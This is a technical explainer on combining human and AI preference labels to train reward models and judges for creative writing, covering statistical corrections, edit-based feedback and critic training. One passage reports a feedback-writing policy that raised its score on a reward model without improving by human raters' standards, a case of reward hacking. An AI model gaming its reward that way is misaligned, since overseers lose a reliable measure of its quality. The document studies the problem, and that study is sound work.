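A more useful figure would be the cost of a given improvement in the finished writing, as judged by readers. No one can calculate this from the creative-writing studies, because none of them trained comparable policies on human labels and on AI labels. Developers can at least include the cost of checking an AI judge in the cost of AI feedback. Measuring the judge's agreement with readers to within about five percentage points takes roughly 300 usable pairs labeled by humans. At $30 each, these cost $9,000, more than 50 times as much as the 10,000 AI labels they would be used to check.

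## How can human preference data be combined with AI feedback?

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of feedback is to put all the labels into one training set. This does little good when AI labels far outnumber human ones. If an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs of stories and readers label 500, the readers' choices make up less than 5% of the data. A reward model trained on that mixture will mostly learn the AI judge's taste, errors included. Developers have four better options:

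- They can train the judge on human preferences and then let it label everything else.
- They can let an AI judge label most pairs and send selected ones to people.
- They can have people label a sample of the pairs that the AI judge has labelled, measure its errors there, and correct for them.
- They can go back to people during training and update the judge with their choices between the policy's latest stories.

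### Training the judge on human preferences first

The developer collects comparisons from readers, sets some aside as a test, and trains a judge on the rest. The test pairs measure how often the judge agrees with the readers. If it agrees often enough, it then labels new pairs or scores the policy's drafts on its own. LitBench's reward models fit this pattern, as does Gold, the reference judge in the fiction study by Raychev and colleagues.

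Few projects have enough human comparisons for this, so developers supplement the ones they have. Xia and colleagues trained StoryReward, their story judge, on four kinds of pairs, and only about 6% of the pairs record what readers did.

| Kind of pair | Approximate number | Story that counts as better | What the label rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 6,000 | The one with more readers on Douban, a Chinese site | Readers' behaviour |
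| Rewriting | 30,000 | A human original, against a language model's altered version | An assumption, checked on 20 samples |
| Guided continuation | 10,000 | The continuation by a model that had seen the human author's | An assumption, checked on 20 samples |
| Machine-written | 54,000 | The one that a larger model picked, or that a larger model wrote | AI judgement, or an assumption about model size |

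For the popularity pairs, the team matched stories of the same genre or from the same author's column. GPT-4o read the two titles and summaries and wrote a premise that could have led to both stories. The stories' writers had never seen that premise, so the judge can learn from these pairs which stories attract readers, but very little about following a prompt.

About 40% of the training set relies on the two assumptions that were checked on 20 samples. Even if all 20 samples had confirmed an assumption, up to 14% of the labels based on it could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. For the rewritten stories, that would be up to about 4,200 pairs.

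Xia and colleagues first trained a judge to prefer human-written stories to machine-written ones. It scored below 30% on StoryRMB, where guessing scores 25%. They suspect that it had learned to spot superficial differences in language. Guided continuation reduces this problem because language models write both texts.

Training on the final mixture raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on StoryRMB from 53.5% to 75.0%. The same data raised the score of a Llama model of the same size from 24.3% to 61.4%, so the starting model also matters a lot. WQRM, a reward model based on writers' edits, scored only 24.0%, which shows that human data don't guarantee a good score.

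To measure what each kind of pair contributed, the team replaced it with an equal number of pairs in which the larger model's story counted as better. Replacing the rewritten stories lowered the average most, by about five points. The paper reports that replacing the popularity pairs lowered the average to 73.9%, but weighting its scores for the five qualities by the number of test sets gives 75.0%, the same as the average with no pairs replaced.

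The popularity pairs seemed to change what the judge was good at. Without them, its accuracy fell from 78.8% to 70.4% on the sets that depended on creativity, but rose from 71.6% to 78.6% on those that depended on characterisation.

StoryRMB and the training data are both built on the assumption that human-written stories are better, so a second test used people's rankings. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and two annotators ranked them, with a third settling disagreements. Each judge model then picked one story per premise. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, StoryReward picked the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time.

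The stories StoryReward chose mixed very short and very long sentences more than the reference stories did. Xia and colleagues suggest that StoryReward may treat this variation as a sign of quality because human writing has more of it. A policy trained on StoryReward could learn the same variation without writing any better, so developers should monitor its sentence lengths.

### Giving an AI judge human examples to follow

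Human labels can also guide a general-purpose language model that has not trained on them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used this approach on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, mostly for general assistant tasks, and kept 26 million. The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. People check a small set of pairs under strict rules.
2. Language models label a larger set, and a reward model trains on their labels.
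3. The reward model predicts the human-checked labels. A program then retrieves unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Language models label the retrieved pairs. Their prompt includes similar pairs that people have already labelled, as examples.

The number of pairs retrieved depends on the probability $p$ that the reward model gave to the human choice. If $p$ is 0.5 or less, the program retrieves eight pairs. Otherwise it retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at 0.6 and one at 0.9. Each round therefore adds the most data where the reward model is worst at predicting human choices.

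This stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage sorted the remaining tens of millions without human labelling. It kept existing labels that matched the trained reward models' predictions and used language models to re-evaluate many of the others.

As with LitBench, filtering mattered more than quantity. In an early version, training on 12 million extra unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the gain from their filtering.

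These gains may be smaller for fiction. Liu and colleagues also compared three ways for people to label the pairs. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what to look for in each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, increased it to 3.2. Reading two stories and picking one is most like the first condition, and its 0.4-point gain is smaller than the differences of up to 0.6 points that the team had already found between its three samples. Search engines are also less useful for comparing stories, because they can help settle factual disputes but can't establish which story is better.

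Keeping only labels that several models agree on could also remove minority tastes, so the dataset would make readers seem to agree more than they do.

### Sending selected pairs to people

Developers who can afford human labels for only some pairs commonly choose the pairs on which the AI judge is least certain. The judge compares every pair in both orders, and people label those for which its preference changes with the order or its preference probability is close to 50%. The other pairs keep their AI labels.

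This rule misses errors that the judge makes confidently. In the WritingPreferenceBench sample, for example, Kimi K2.6 seldom contradicted itself but often disagreed with the annotators. At those rates, the rule would send 106 of every 1,000 pairs to people and keep about 380 AI labels that the annotators would have reversed.

Labeling the pairs a judge is uncertain about can also be poor value for money. The judge may be uncertain because the stories are equally good, and unanimous labels for such pairs are the most expensive to get.

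Developers can reduce both problems by sending people a random sample of pairs as well as the uncertain ones. The random sample will include some of the judge's high-confidence errors, which may have something in common. If the judge keeps rejecting good stories with little description, for example, the developer can send people more pairs of that kind.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) uses a learned router that tries to predict where human labels will help most. The researchers began with about 10,000 pairs that had both human and AI labels. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, then fitted a separate model to predict how well a given mixture would work. The router chooses the mixture with the best predicted performance.

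Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures of human and AI labels outperformed those trained on either kind alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns. The prompts were general requests, and the router was fitted to score well on a general benchmark. For fiction, a developer would need to fit a new router to a test set labelled by readers.

### Correcting AI labels from a shared sample

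Suppose a developer wants to know how often readers would prefer the new policy's story (A) to the old policy's story (B). An AI judge compares 10,000 pairs and picks A 70% of the time. The developer collects both the judge's pick and a reader's pick on another 500 pairs, chosen at random from the same source.

| | Reader picks A | Reader picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge picks A | 240 | 110 | 350 |
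| AI judge picks B | 35 | 115 | 150 |
| Total | 275 | 225 | 500 |

On the shared pairs, the judge picked A 70% of the time and readers picked it 55% of the time. The judge therefore overstates the new policy's win rate by about 15 percentage points. The developer can subtract that error from the result on the 10,000 pairs, which gives 55%. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. A more general version gives the AI labels a weight $w$:

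$$\text{estimate} = \bar{H} + w\,(\bar{A}_{\text{large}} - \bar{A}_{\text{shared}})$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the readers' rate, and the other two terms are the judge's rates on the large set and on the shared pairs. A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The judge's two rates are equal in this example, so the estimate is 55% at any weight. If the judge had picked A 72% of the time in the large set, the estimate would be 57% with a weight of 1 and 55.9% with a weight of 0.43.

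The weight also affects the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate. With $n$ shared pairs and $N$ pairs labelled only by the judge, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_H^2 - 2wc + w^2\sigma_A^2\left(1+\frac{n}{N}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_A^2$ are the variances of the human and AI labels, and $c$ is their covariance, which measures how far they move together. In this example, $\sigma_H^2$ is 0.2475, $\sigma_A^2$ is 0.21 and $c$ is 0.095. The error is smallest when

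$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma_A^2(1+n/N)} = \frac{0.095}{0.21 \times 1.05} \approx 0.43$$

| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI labels alone | 70.0% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 AI and 500 human labels, pooled | 69.3% | 0.4 |
| 500 human labels alone | 55.0% | 2.2 |
| Full correction, weight 1 | 55.0% | 2.4 |
| Weighted correction, weight 0.43 | 55.0% | 2.0 |

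The first two methods' estimates are both about 15 points too high, even though they look the most precise. The full correction removes the bias but has a larger standard error than the human labels alone, because it adds too much of the judge's random disagreement with readers. The weighted correction has the same standard error as about 600 human labels, so the AI labels add as much precision as about 100 extra readings. At the earlier illustrative prices, those readings would cost $600 and the 10,000 AI labels $160.

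More labels from the same judge would add almost nothing. With an unlimited supply, the 500 human labels would be worth

$$\frac{500}{1-r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the human and AI labels. In this example $r$ is 0.42, which gives a ceiling of about 605. A judge whose correlation with readers was 0.7 would raise the ceiling to 980, so improving the judge helps far more than running it on more pairs.

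The full correction helps only when the judge is fairly accurate. When the win rate is near 50% and the judge has little overall bias, the full correction beats human labels alone only if the judge and readers disagree on fewer than about 25% of pairs. On LitBench, even the best judge without special training disagreed with Reddit voters on 27% of pairs.

### Using the correction in training

The same idea works for a training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, a different team from StoryReward's, call their version debiased DPO, or DDPO. It first calculates the ordinary DPO loss with AI labels. On the pairs that people also labelled, it calculates the loss twice, once with each kind of label, and subtracts the average difference:

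$$L_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = L_{\mathrm{AI}} - \left(L_{\mathrm{AI}}^{\mathrm{shared}} - L_{\mathrm{human}}^{\mathrm{shared}}\right)$$

If an older model wrote the shared pairs, each pair is also weighted by how much more likely the current generator is to write its two texts than the older model was. These weights become unmanageable for stories. If the current generator gives every token of a 2,000-token story 1.01 times the probability the older model gave it, that story alone multiplies the pair's weight by more than 400 million. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the shared pairs at random from those the AI judge is labelling.

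Xia and colleagues tested DDPO on film-review continuations, summaries and dialogue. When sampled with low randomness, the DDPO policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.8% of the time, according to GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary DPO reached 65.0% with the same mixture of labels and 80.4% when every label was correct. But the "AI labels" in this test were human labels, 40% of them flipped at random. Random flips don't favour long stories or elaborate descriptions, so the result doesn't show that DDPO can remove such a bias.

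In another dialogue test with more realistic errors, a larger Qwen model stood in for the human readers and a smaller one was the AI judge. They agreed on 62% of pairs. DDPO reached a win rate of 79.1%, compared with 72.3% for the uncorrected mixture and 83.7% for labels from the larger model alone. None of the DDPO tests included a policy trained only on the small human-labelled subset. That comparison matters because the full correction did worse than human labels alone in the win-rate example.

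The paper's second method, DIPO, directly raises the estimated chance that the policy's output beats the starting model's, without using the Bradley-Terry formula. A variant called DIPO+ adds the estimate from human labels alone to the corrected one. Averaging the two would be the same as giving the AI labels a weight of 0.5, close to the ideal 0.43 in the example. On summaries, DIPO+ raised the win rate from 71.7% to 77.6%. However, adding the estimates instead of averaging them roughly doubles the reward relative to the drift penalty, so part of the gain could come from a weaker penalty.

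### DeDPO and the evidence from images

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar correction to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. They kept the human labels for 1,250 of 5,000 image pairs and had a model that reads both images and text label the other 3,750. The table gives the results as PickScores, which come from a reward model trained on people's choices between images.

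| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

On this dataset, the corrected mixture did about as well as using human labels for every pair. The advantage was much less clear on a second dataset, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.61 with either 1,250 or 5,000 human labels, and the uncorrected mixture slightly outscored the corrected one (21.69 against 21.66).

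Some of the improvement may not come from the information in the AI labels. CLIP, an older image-text model, agreed with people on only about half the pairs, no better than guessing, so its labels should have added nothing once corrected. They added nothing with SDXL, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 21.90 with them, almost the same as with the much better judge. Chance or a side effect of the changed loss could explain this.

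The corrected SDXL model and the one trained entirely on human labels had almost identical automatic scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the corrected model's images in about 57% of comparisons and the other model's in about 30%. Human raters also need to judge the images to determine whether the automatic scores missed a real improvement or Gemini's choices reflect its own bias.

The correction can push very hard on individual pairs. Write the label as 1 if the first output is better and 0 if the second is. Pham and colleagues show that their loss is the same as training on the AI label plus a multiple of its error:

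$$\text{new label} = \text{AI label} + \frac{\text{all pairs}}{\text{human-labelled pairs}}\,(\text{human label} - \text{AI label})$$

With a quarter of the pairs labelled by people, the multiple is 4. If the judge's label is 1 and the reader's is 0, the policy trains towards a label of −3. With 500 human labels among 10,500 pairs, that label would be −20. Labels outside the range from 0 to 1 are correct on average, but for such a pair the loss keeps falling as the two probabilities move further apart, and if the policy could memorise these pairs, training would keep pushing them apart without limit. A developer with very few human labels should therefore use a smaller weight and stop training early.

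Extra AI labels soon stopped helping here too. With about 1,200 human labels, the corrected model scored 21.91 with 3,000 AI labels, 21.96 with 38,000 and 21.89 with 98,000. Without the correction, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000.

A developer who uses human preferences both to train a judge and to correct its labels should split the data in two and use one part for each purpose. If the judge has memorised readers' choices on the 500 shared pairs, it will appear to make no errors, and the correction will be close to zero even if the judge is badly biased on other pairs.

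### Dividing a budget between kinds of human label

People can also give labels of different prices. In Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, two AI models each guess a value, such as a politeness score for an online request. A person can supply the true score at a cost of $\rho$, or say which guess is closer at a cost of 1. If the developer buys $n_{\text{full}}$ full scores and $n_{\text{choice}}$ quick choices, the budget $B$ requires

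$$\rho\, n_{\text{full}} + n_{\text{choice}} \le B$$

A method called PCAL divides a labelling budget between full scores and quick choices. If a full score costs 5 and a quick choice costs 1, for example, a budget of 1,000 buys 200 full scores, or 100 full scores and 500 quick choices. PCAL first uses a set of fully labelled items to learn how informative each kind of label is. It then gives every other item a probability of getting a full score, a quick choice or no human label, and sets these probabilities to make the final estimate as precise as possible within the budget.

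Dong and colleagues prove that some full scores are always necessary, because the estimate won't converge to the right answer without them. Quick choices are worth buying only when they provide enough information for their price. In the politeness test, the team derived the quick choices from existing human scores, so real annotators could make mistakes that these choices don't contain. PCAL estimates a statistic and doesn't train a model.

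For stories, asking a reader which of two judges' scores is closer may save very little time over asking for the reader's own score. If one judge gives a lighthouse story 6 and another gives it 9, the reader has to read the whole story either way. Giving their own score would take only a few more seconds, and it would also show which judge was closer. The trade-off between time and detail matters more when a full label takes extra work, such as a written assessment by an editor.

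### Refreshing the judge during training

To keep a judge from going stale, the developer can update it with human labels on the policy's latest stories:

1. Save a snapshot and generate new pairs of stories from it.
2. Have readers and the current judge compare the same pairs.
3. Use some of the readers' choices to update the judge and keep the rest as a test.
4. Adopt the new judge only if it agrees with readers more often on the test pairs and hasn't become much worse on older ones.
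5. Resume training from the best snapshot.

Simply adding the new pairs to the old training set may have no visible effect. If the old set were the size of LitBench's, 300 new pairs would make up 0.7% of the total. To give them a fifth of the total training weight, the developer would have to weight each one about 37 times as heavily as normal, and the judge might then memorise them. A short extra round of training on a more even mixture of old and new pairs would be a reasonable alternative.

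Skywork's reward model generally improved over eight rounds as filtered pairs accumulated, which offers some support for updating a judge repeatedly. But those pairs came from public datasets, so the results don't show whether an updated judge can accurately score outputs from a policy that has learned to exploit the old one.

In *MusicRL* (2024), Cideron and colleagues collected about 300,000 preferences from users who compared clips from Google's music generator, MusicLM. They trained one version of the model on a reward learned from those preferences and another on automatic scores for audio quality and for how well the music matched the text prompt. Human raters preferred both versions to the original MusicLM, and they liked a third version, trained with both kinds of reward, best.

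The automatic scores in MusicRL were useful, but the team found that audio quality and matching the prompt explained only part of what listeners preferred. MusicRL is only partial evidence for refreshing a judge, because users compared clips from the original model and the team did not repeat the process with clips from the improved one.

### A judge for one reader

All of these methods normally aim at the average reader, so they can't resolve a real difference in taste. A developer could instead fit a judge to one person. One way is to learn a general score from everyone and an adjustment for each reader:

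$$P(\text{reader } z \text{ says yes}) = \sigma\big(f(x) + b_z(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the general score for story $x$, and $b_z(x)$ is the adjustment for reader $z$. Suppose readers are asked whether a story is original, and the story's general score is 0.5. A strict reader with an adjustment of −1.2 would say yes 33% of the time, and a generous one with an adjustment of 0.8 would say yes 79% of the time.

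*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate method on 48 stories. Three experts had answered five yes-or-no questions about each story's originality and flexibility, giving 720 verdicts with written explanations. One model estimates how much an expert's explanation changes its own assessment of the story. A second model predicts the expert's verdict from the size of that change, the story and the question.

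With a 7-billion-parameter model, agreement with the individual experts rose from a kappa of 0.17 under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.43. The predictions correlated at 0.61 with the experts' verdicts, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5 given one example from the same expert.

It's unclear whether the method could predict an expert's opinion of a new story. The formula for the change in view requires the expert's explanation of their verdict, but Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues say the finished judge receives only the story and the question. If the judge did receive the explanation during testing, it could have inferred the verdict from it. The team also split the data by individual verdict, so a test story could have appeared in training with a different question or expert.

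Testing a personal judge on yes-or-no verdicts may also overstate how useful it would be for training. The judge can predict those verdicts better by learning how strict each expert is, but that doesn't help it predict which of two stories an expert will prefer, because the expert's strictness applies equally to both. To train on preference pairs, the developer needs to know which features a particular reader values more than other readers do, and the most direct way to find out is to have that reader compare stories.

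## What do edits and critiques add to a choice between two texts?

A reader who compares two stories reports only which one is better. The choice doesn't show which sentence led to it, why that sentence failed, or whether both stories were poor. An edit shows where a fault is and what the reader would write instead, and a critique gives the reader's reasons for a judgment.

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid professional writers to edit AI-written paragraphs. In one paragraph, a woman called Sarah reaches for the cabinet where her mother always kept the coffee, and stops. Her realisation that she is alone is described as having "settled over her like a heavy blanket". The table shows what a model could learn about that sentence from three kinds of feedback. The edit is real, and the critique is an illustration.

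| Feedback | What the reader provides | What training can use |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Picks this paragraph over another | The whole paragraph becomes more likely, blanket included |
| Edit | Replaces the sentence with "This time, though, she was alone. Her mother would never come back." | The new sentence is better than the old one here |
| Critique | Says that the simile is worn out and that the coffee has already shown her loneliness | A reason that may apply to other sentences, if the model can work out how |

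The formula for DPO shows why an edit is more precise. DPO trains on the difference between the log-probabilities of two texts, and each of these is a sum over tokens:

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If one text is an edited copy of the other, every token before the first change has the same value in both sums and cancels. Unchanged tokens after that point nearly cancel, because only the words before them differ. Training therefore acts mainly on what the editor changed. With two separately written drafts, very little cancels, so training penalizes the rejected draft's good sentences along with its bad ones.

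The extra detail in edits and critiques is not always useful. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, analysed a dataset of assistant replies that people had compared, scored and commented on. Individual choices contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference, and scores and comments added little. But this test favours choices, because the overall preference was itself a choice. The survey concludes that comments help more when the aim is to locate a fault or state a style requirement.

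### How professional writers edited AI prose

The edited paragraphs form a corpus called LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). The team began with published paragraphs, mostly fiction from *The New Yorker*, and had GPT-4o write a question that each paragraph would answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote new answers, averaging 205 words. The team instructed the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, but writers still found such faults in the answers.

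Eight writers first edited 200 paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories, and kept a category only if at least four writers had contributed to it. The examples below come from *Can AI writing be salvaged?*

| Fault | AI version | Writer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cliché | Loneliness settles like a heavy blanket | "Her mother would never come back." |
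| Unnecessary exposition | An expressway is "a concrete behemoth" with long shadows over a desolate landscape | It "cast a long shadow" |
| Purple prose | Sobs emerge from a "deep well of unspoken expectations" | "She cried without relief." |
| Poor sentence structure | One long sentence covers a friend's laughter and slurred words | Several short sentences |
| Lack of specificity | A doctor's fall begins with "whispered concerns" | The text lists the injuries he treated |
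| Awkward phrasing | The sky "seemed to hover" | The sky "hovered" |
| Inconsistent tense | Snowflakes "began to drift" | Snowflakes "drifted" |

Eighteen writers then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, or about eight per paragraph. They chose a category for each edit, so LAMP pairs each edit with a very short critique. They chose "Other" only ten times, though people tend to pick from the categories they are given.

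The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. A paragraph about a driver waiting out a storm rose from 3.3 to 7.0 on the normalised scale. The second score is less trustworthy than the first because the writers were scoring their own edits.

Writers earned $100 for editing a batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours, or seven minutes per paragraph. They earned $4 per paragraph, or roughly 50 cents per edit. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid trained writers $7.50 to compare two short excerpts and explain the choice, so an edit doesn't have to cost more than an expert's comparison. Editing loses this advantage with longer texts because, at the same pace, a 1,500-word story would take over 50 minutes to edit, while reading two stories of that length takes about 12.

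Some edits do more than correct the prose. In one paragraph, the AI wrote that a character, Sophia, took her smoking breaks at precise times, and the writer replaced the sentence with a remark that old age lets people stop caring what others think. A model trained on this pair learns something about the writer's idea of Sophia as well as about prose.

### A reward model trained on 1,000 edited samples

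Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used LAMP to train reward models called WQRM. They count 1,282 pairs in LAMP, more than the 1,057 paragraphs in its original description, and trained on 1,000 of the pairs. Each pair produced four training examples. Two compare the draft with the edited version, once in each order, with the edited version as the winner. The other two are each text alone with its score. The best model is small and returns a number instead of writing an answer.

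The team tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five existing datasets. The table includes two general-purpose judges and Pangram, a commercial AI detector.

| Dataset | What the judge compares | WQRM | o3 | GPT-4o | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI texts | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
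| LAMP test set | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Acclaimed authors and trained writers imitating them | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | AI answers, judged by a crowd | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

Most of the untrained judges averaged close to the 50% expected from guessing, although OpenAI's o3 did clearly better. The averages can be misleading because the human text is the labelled winner in every Synthetic Mirror pair, as the detector's perfect score shows. GPT-4o's 7.5% on that dataset therefore shows a strong and consistent preference for AI text, and WQRM's near-perfect score may mean only that it can recognise AI prose. Without Synthetic Mirror, WQRM's average falls to 67.9% and o3's to 63.5%, which cuts WQRM's lead from ten points to about four. WQRM did no better than guessing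 on the crowd's choices, so expert editors' taste did not predict what that crowd preferred.

The versions of WQRM allow a rare comparison of what each part of the feedback contributed. A model trained only on preference pairs, which record which version was better, averaged 67.7%. One trained only on the writers' scores averaged 73.4%, and one trained on both averaged 74.3%. Most of that difference came from Art or Artifice, where the pairs-only model scored 54.2%. Reducing an edit to a preference pair therefore seems to discard useful information about how good each text is.

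Written explanations also helped, at least for a larger model. The team collected five explanations from two professional writers and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write similar ones for the LAMP pairs. Including these explanations in the training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average from 57.6% to 70.2%. The explanations were mostly AI feedback, so this doesn't show what a full set of human critiques would have added.

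Nine professional writers then checked WQRM's selections. An editing model trained on LAMP's edits wrote 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts, and WQRM scored them. The writers ranked the original draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring revision. Revisions that scored below the draft were excluded. The writers' rankings agreed with WQRM's scores 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. For gaps of half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time.

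The revision WQRM scored highest had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The editing model alone gave a small improvement, and about three quarters of the total gain came from choosing among its revisions. Chakrabarty and colleagues used WQRM only to choose between finished texts, not to train a writing model, so its resistance to overoptimisation is unknown.

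### Why the same model failed on whole stories

On StoryRMB, WQRM scored 24.0%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The length of its training texts may explain this. LAMP paragraphs run from 150 to 400 words, and most of the fault categories concern sentences, so the model could not have learned from the edits that a story's ending contradicts its opening. The breakdown by Xia and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. WQRM scored 31.1% where fluency separated the best story from the others, but 16.6% where coherence did.

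Yet WQRM did well on Art or Artifice, whose stories are 1,500 to 2,500 words long, choosing correctly in 80.6% of pairs. Recognising human writing could account for much of this score. Each prompt has one human story and three AI stories, so half of the possible pairs set a human story against an AI story. If WQRM got all of those right, it was right on about 61% of the pairs between two AI stories.

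The labels also come from different sources. Professional writers edited LAMP, whereas AI judges helped produce many of StoryRMB's rankings, and a model that has learned to score AI prose low might reject a story that those judges ranked highly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because WQRM picked the labelled winner in only about 272 of StoryRMB's 1,133 sets. Even if all of those were among the 509 sets that a human story won, it would have picked only 53% of the winning human stories. Those stories came from Reddit users, whose unpolished prose may contain some of the faults that LAMP's editors removed.

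Another limitation is that WQRM's scoring examples contained only the text, without the writing instruction, so it couldn't learn from them to judge whether a story answers its prompt. It scored 19.9% on the sets where the answer depended on relevance.

Edited AI drafts also provide few examples of excellent writing. Before using WQRM to score acclaimed authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained it with 100 paragraphs by such authors and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students. They chose the training scores themselves, giving the acclaimed authors' paragraphs 10 and the students' paragraphs 7.5.

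### What users' edits leave unsaid

Editors in LAMP were paid to look for faults. Ordinary users have less reason to be thorough, and they may accept phrases they would never have written. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, by Baumler, Bao and colleagues, tested this with 81 people on tasks such as wedding vows and letters of apology. Participants gave a language model details for a draft of about 150 words, then edited the draft to sound like themselves. They also wrote other pieces without help.

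Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, as measured by an embedding model. But the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to the participants' unaided writing, and less varied than the unaided writing. Even so, the participants considered the edited drafts representative of their style.

A model trained to imitate a user's edit of an AI draft also learns the AI phrases that the user left in. Training it to prefer the edited text to the draft is safer, because most of the unchanged words cancel out, but this doesn't make those phrases less likely either. The user may have liked them or may not have thought of an alternative. A few pieces the user wrote without AI would help show which.

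Conversations also contain feedback. A user who asks a chatbot to make the lighthouse story less sentimental has given a critique, and the log holds the story before and after the change. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* names WildFeedback and a 2025 study led by Liu as sources of supervision from real users' logs. The survey treats these logs as indirect evidence of preference, and they can be ambiguous. Someone who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. A user who asks for a new ending may have changed their mind, in which case the first ending wasn't a mistake.

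### Training on a conversation about a draft

Interactive critique makes this exchange deliberate. Suppose that in a draft of the lighthouse story, the keeper tells the installer that he will be lonely without the lamp.

1. The reader comments: "He shouldn't announce this. Let us work it out."
2. The model revises. The keeper now asks the installer to stay for supper, twice.
3. The reader replies that the loneliness works, but that the second invitation slows the scene.
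4. The model cuts the second invitation, and the reader accepts the draft.

The simplest way to train on this record is to have the model imitate the accepted revision, as the first phase of Constitutional AI did with a model's revisions of its own responses after critiquing them. This doesn't show the model what was wrong with the first draft. The developer can instead form a preference pair from the first draft and the revision, with the revision labeled as better. Without the reader's reply, the developer would only be assuming that the revision was an improvement.

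The developer can also train the critic and reward it when its advice helps. If $s$ is a score for story quality, an obvious reward is the score after revision minus the score before. But a capable model might have improved the story without any advice. A fairer reward compares two revisions of the same draft:

$$r_{\text{critic}} = s(\text{revision with the comment}) - s(\text{revision without it})$$

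If a draft scores 5, a revision without advice scores 6.5 and a revision with the comment scores 7, the comment added 0.5 points of the 2-point gain. This calculation still depends on the judge's scores, so if the judge overvalues description, the critic will learn to recommend more of it.

### A critic trained on human ratings

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, left out the revision step. They trained language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to write feedback, and rewarded the feedback itself on three criteria:

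- Priority means that it addresses the story's biggest problem.
- Specificity means that it applies to this story and wouldn't fit others.
- Actionability means that following it would improve the story.

Three small reward models learned these criteria from people's ratings of 1,920 pieces of AI feedback. Their scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for actionability and 0.54 for priority. During training, the policy generated eight pieces of feedback on each story, and GRPO rewarded those with the highest average of the three scores.

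Five native English speakers with writing or editing experience then rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5.

| Source of the feedback | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before this training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, actionability reward only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

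Training helped, and the simplest reward helped most. The three-part reward seems to have suffered from its weakest component. Averaged over the three story collections, training with this reward raised the policy's score on the priority reward model from 0.67 to 0.87, but the raters' priority score hardly moved. The policy had apparently learned to score higher on that reward model without getting better at finding the biggest problem.

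The raters' agreement was low, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they judged only whether the advice would help. Nobody revised the stories and compared the results, so the study shows that a model can learn to write feedback people find more useful, but not that the feedback produces better fiction. The stories were also short, with average lengths ranging from 62 to 735 words across the three collections.

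### Critique without training

*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses critique only while the stories are being written. Three copies of a language model, given personas such as "Futuristic Writer", each draft a science-fiction story of about 300 words. Each copy comments on the others' drafts, then revises its own without seeing the others' revisions. The process runs for three rounds. The team hoped that keeping revisions private would stop the stories from converging.

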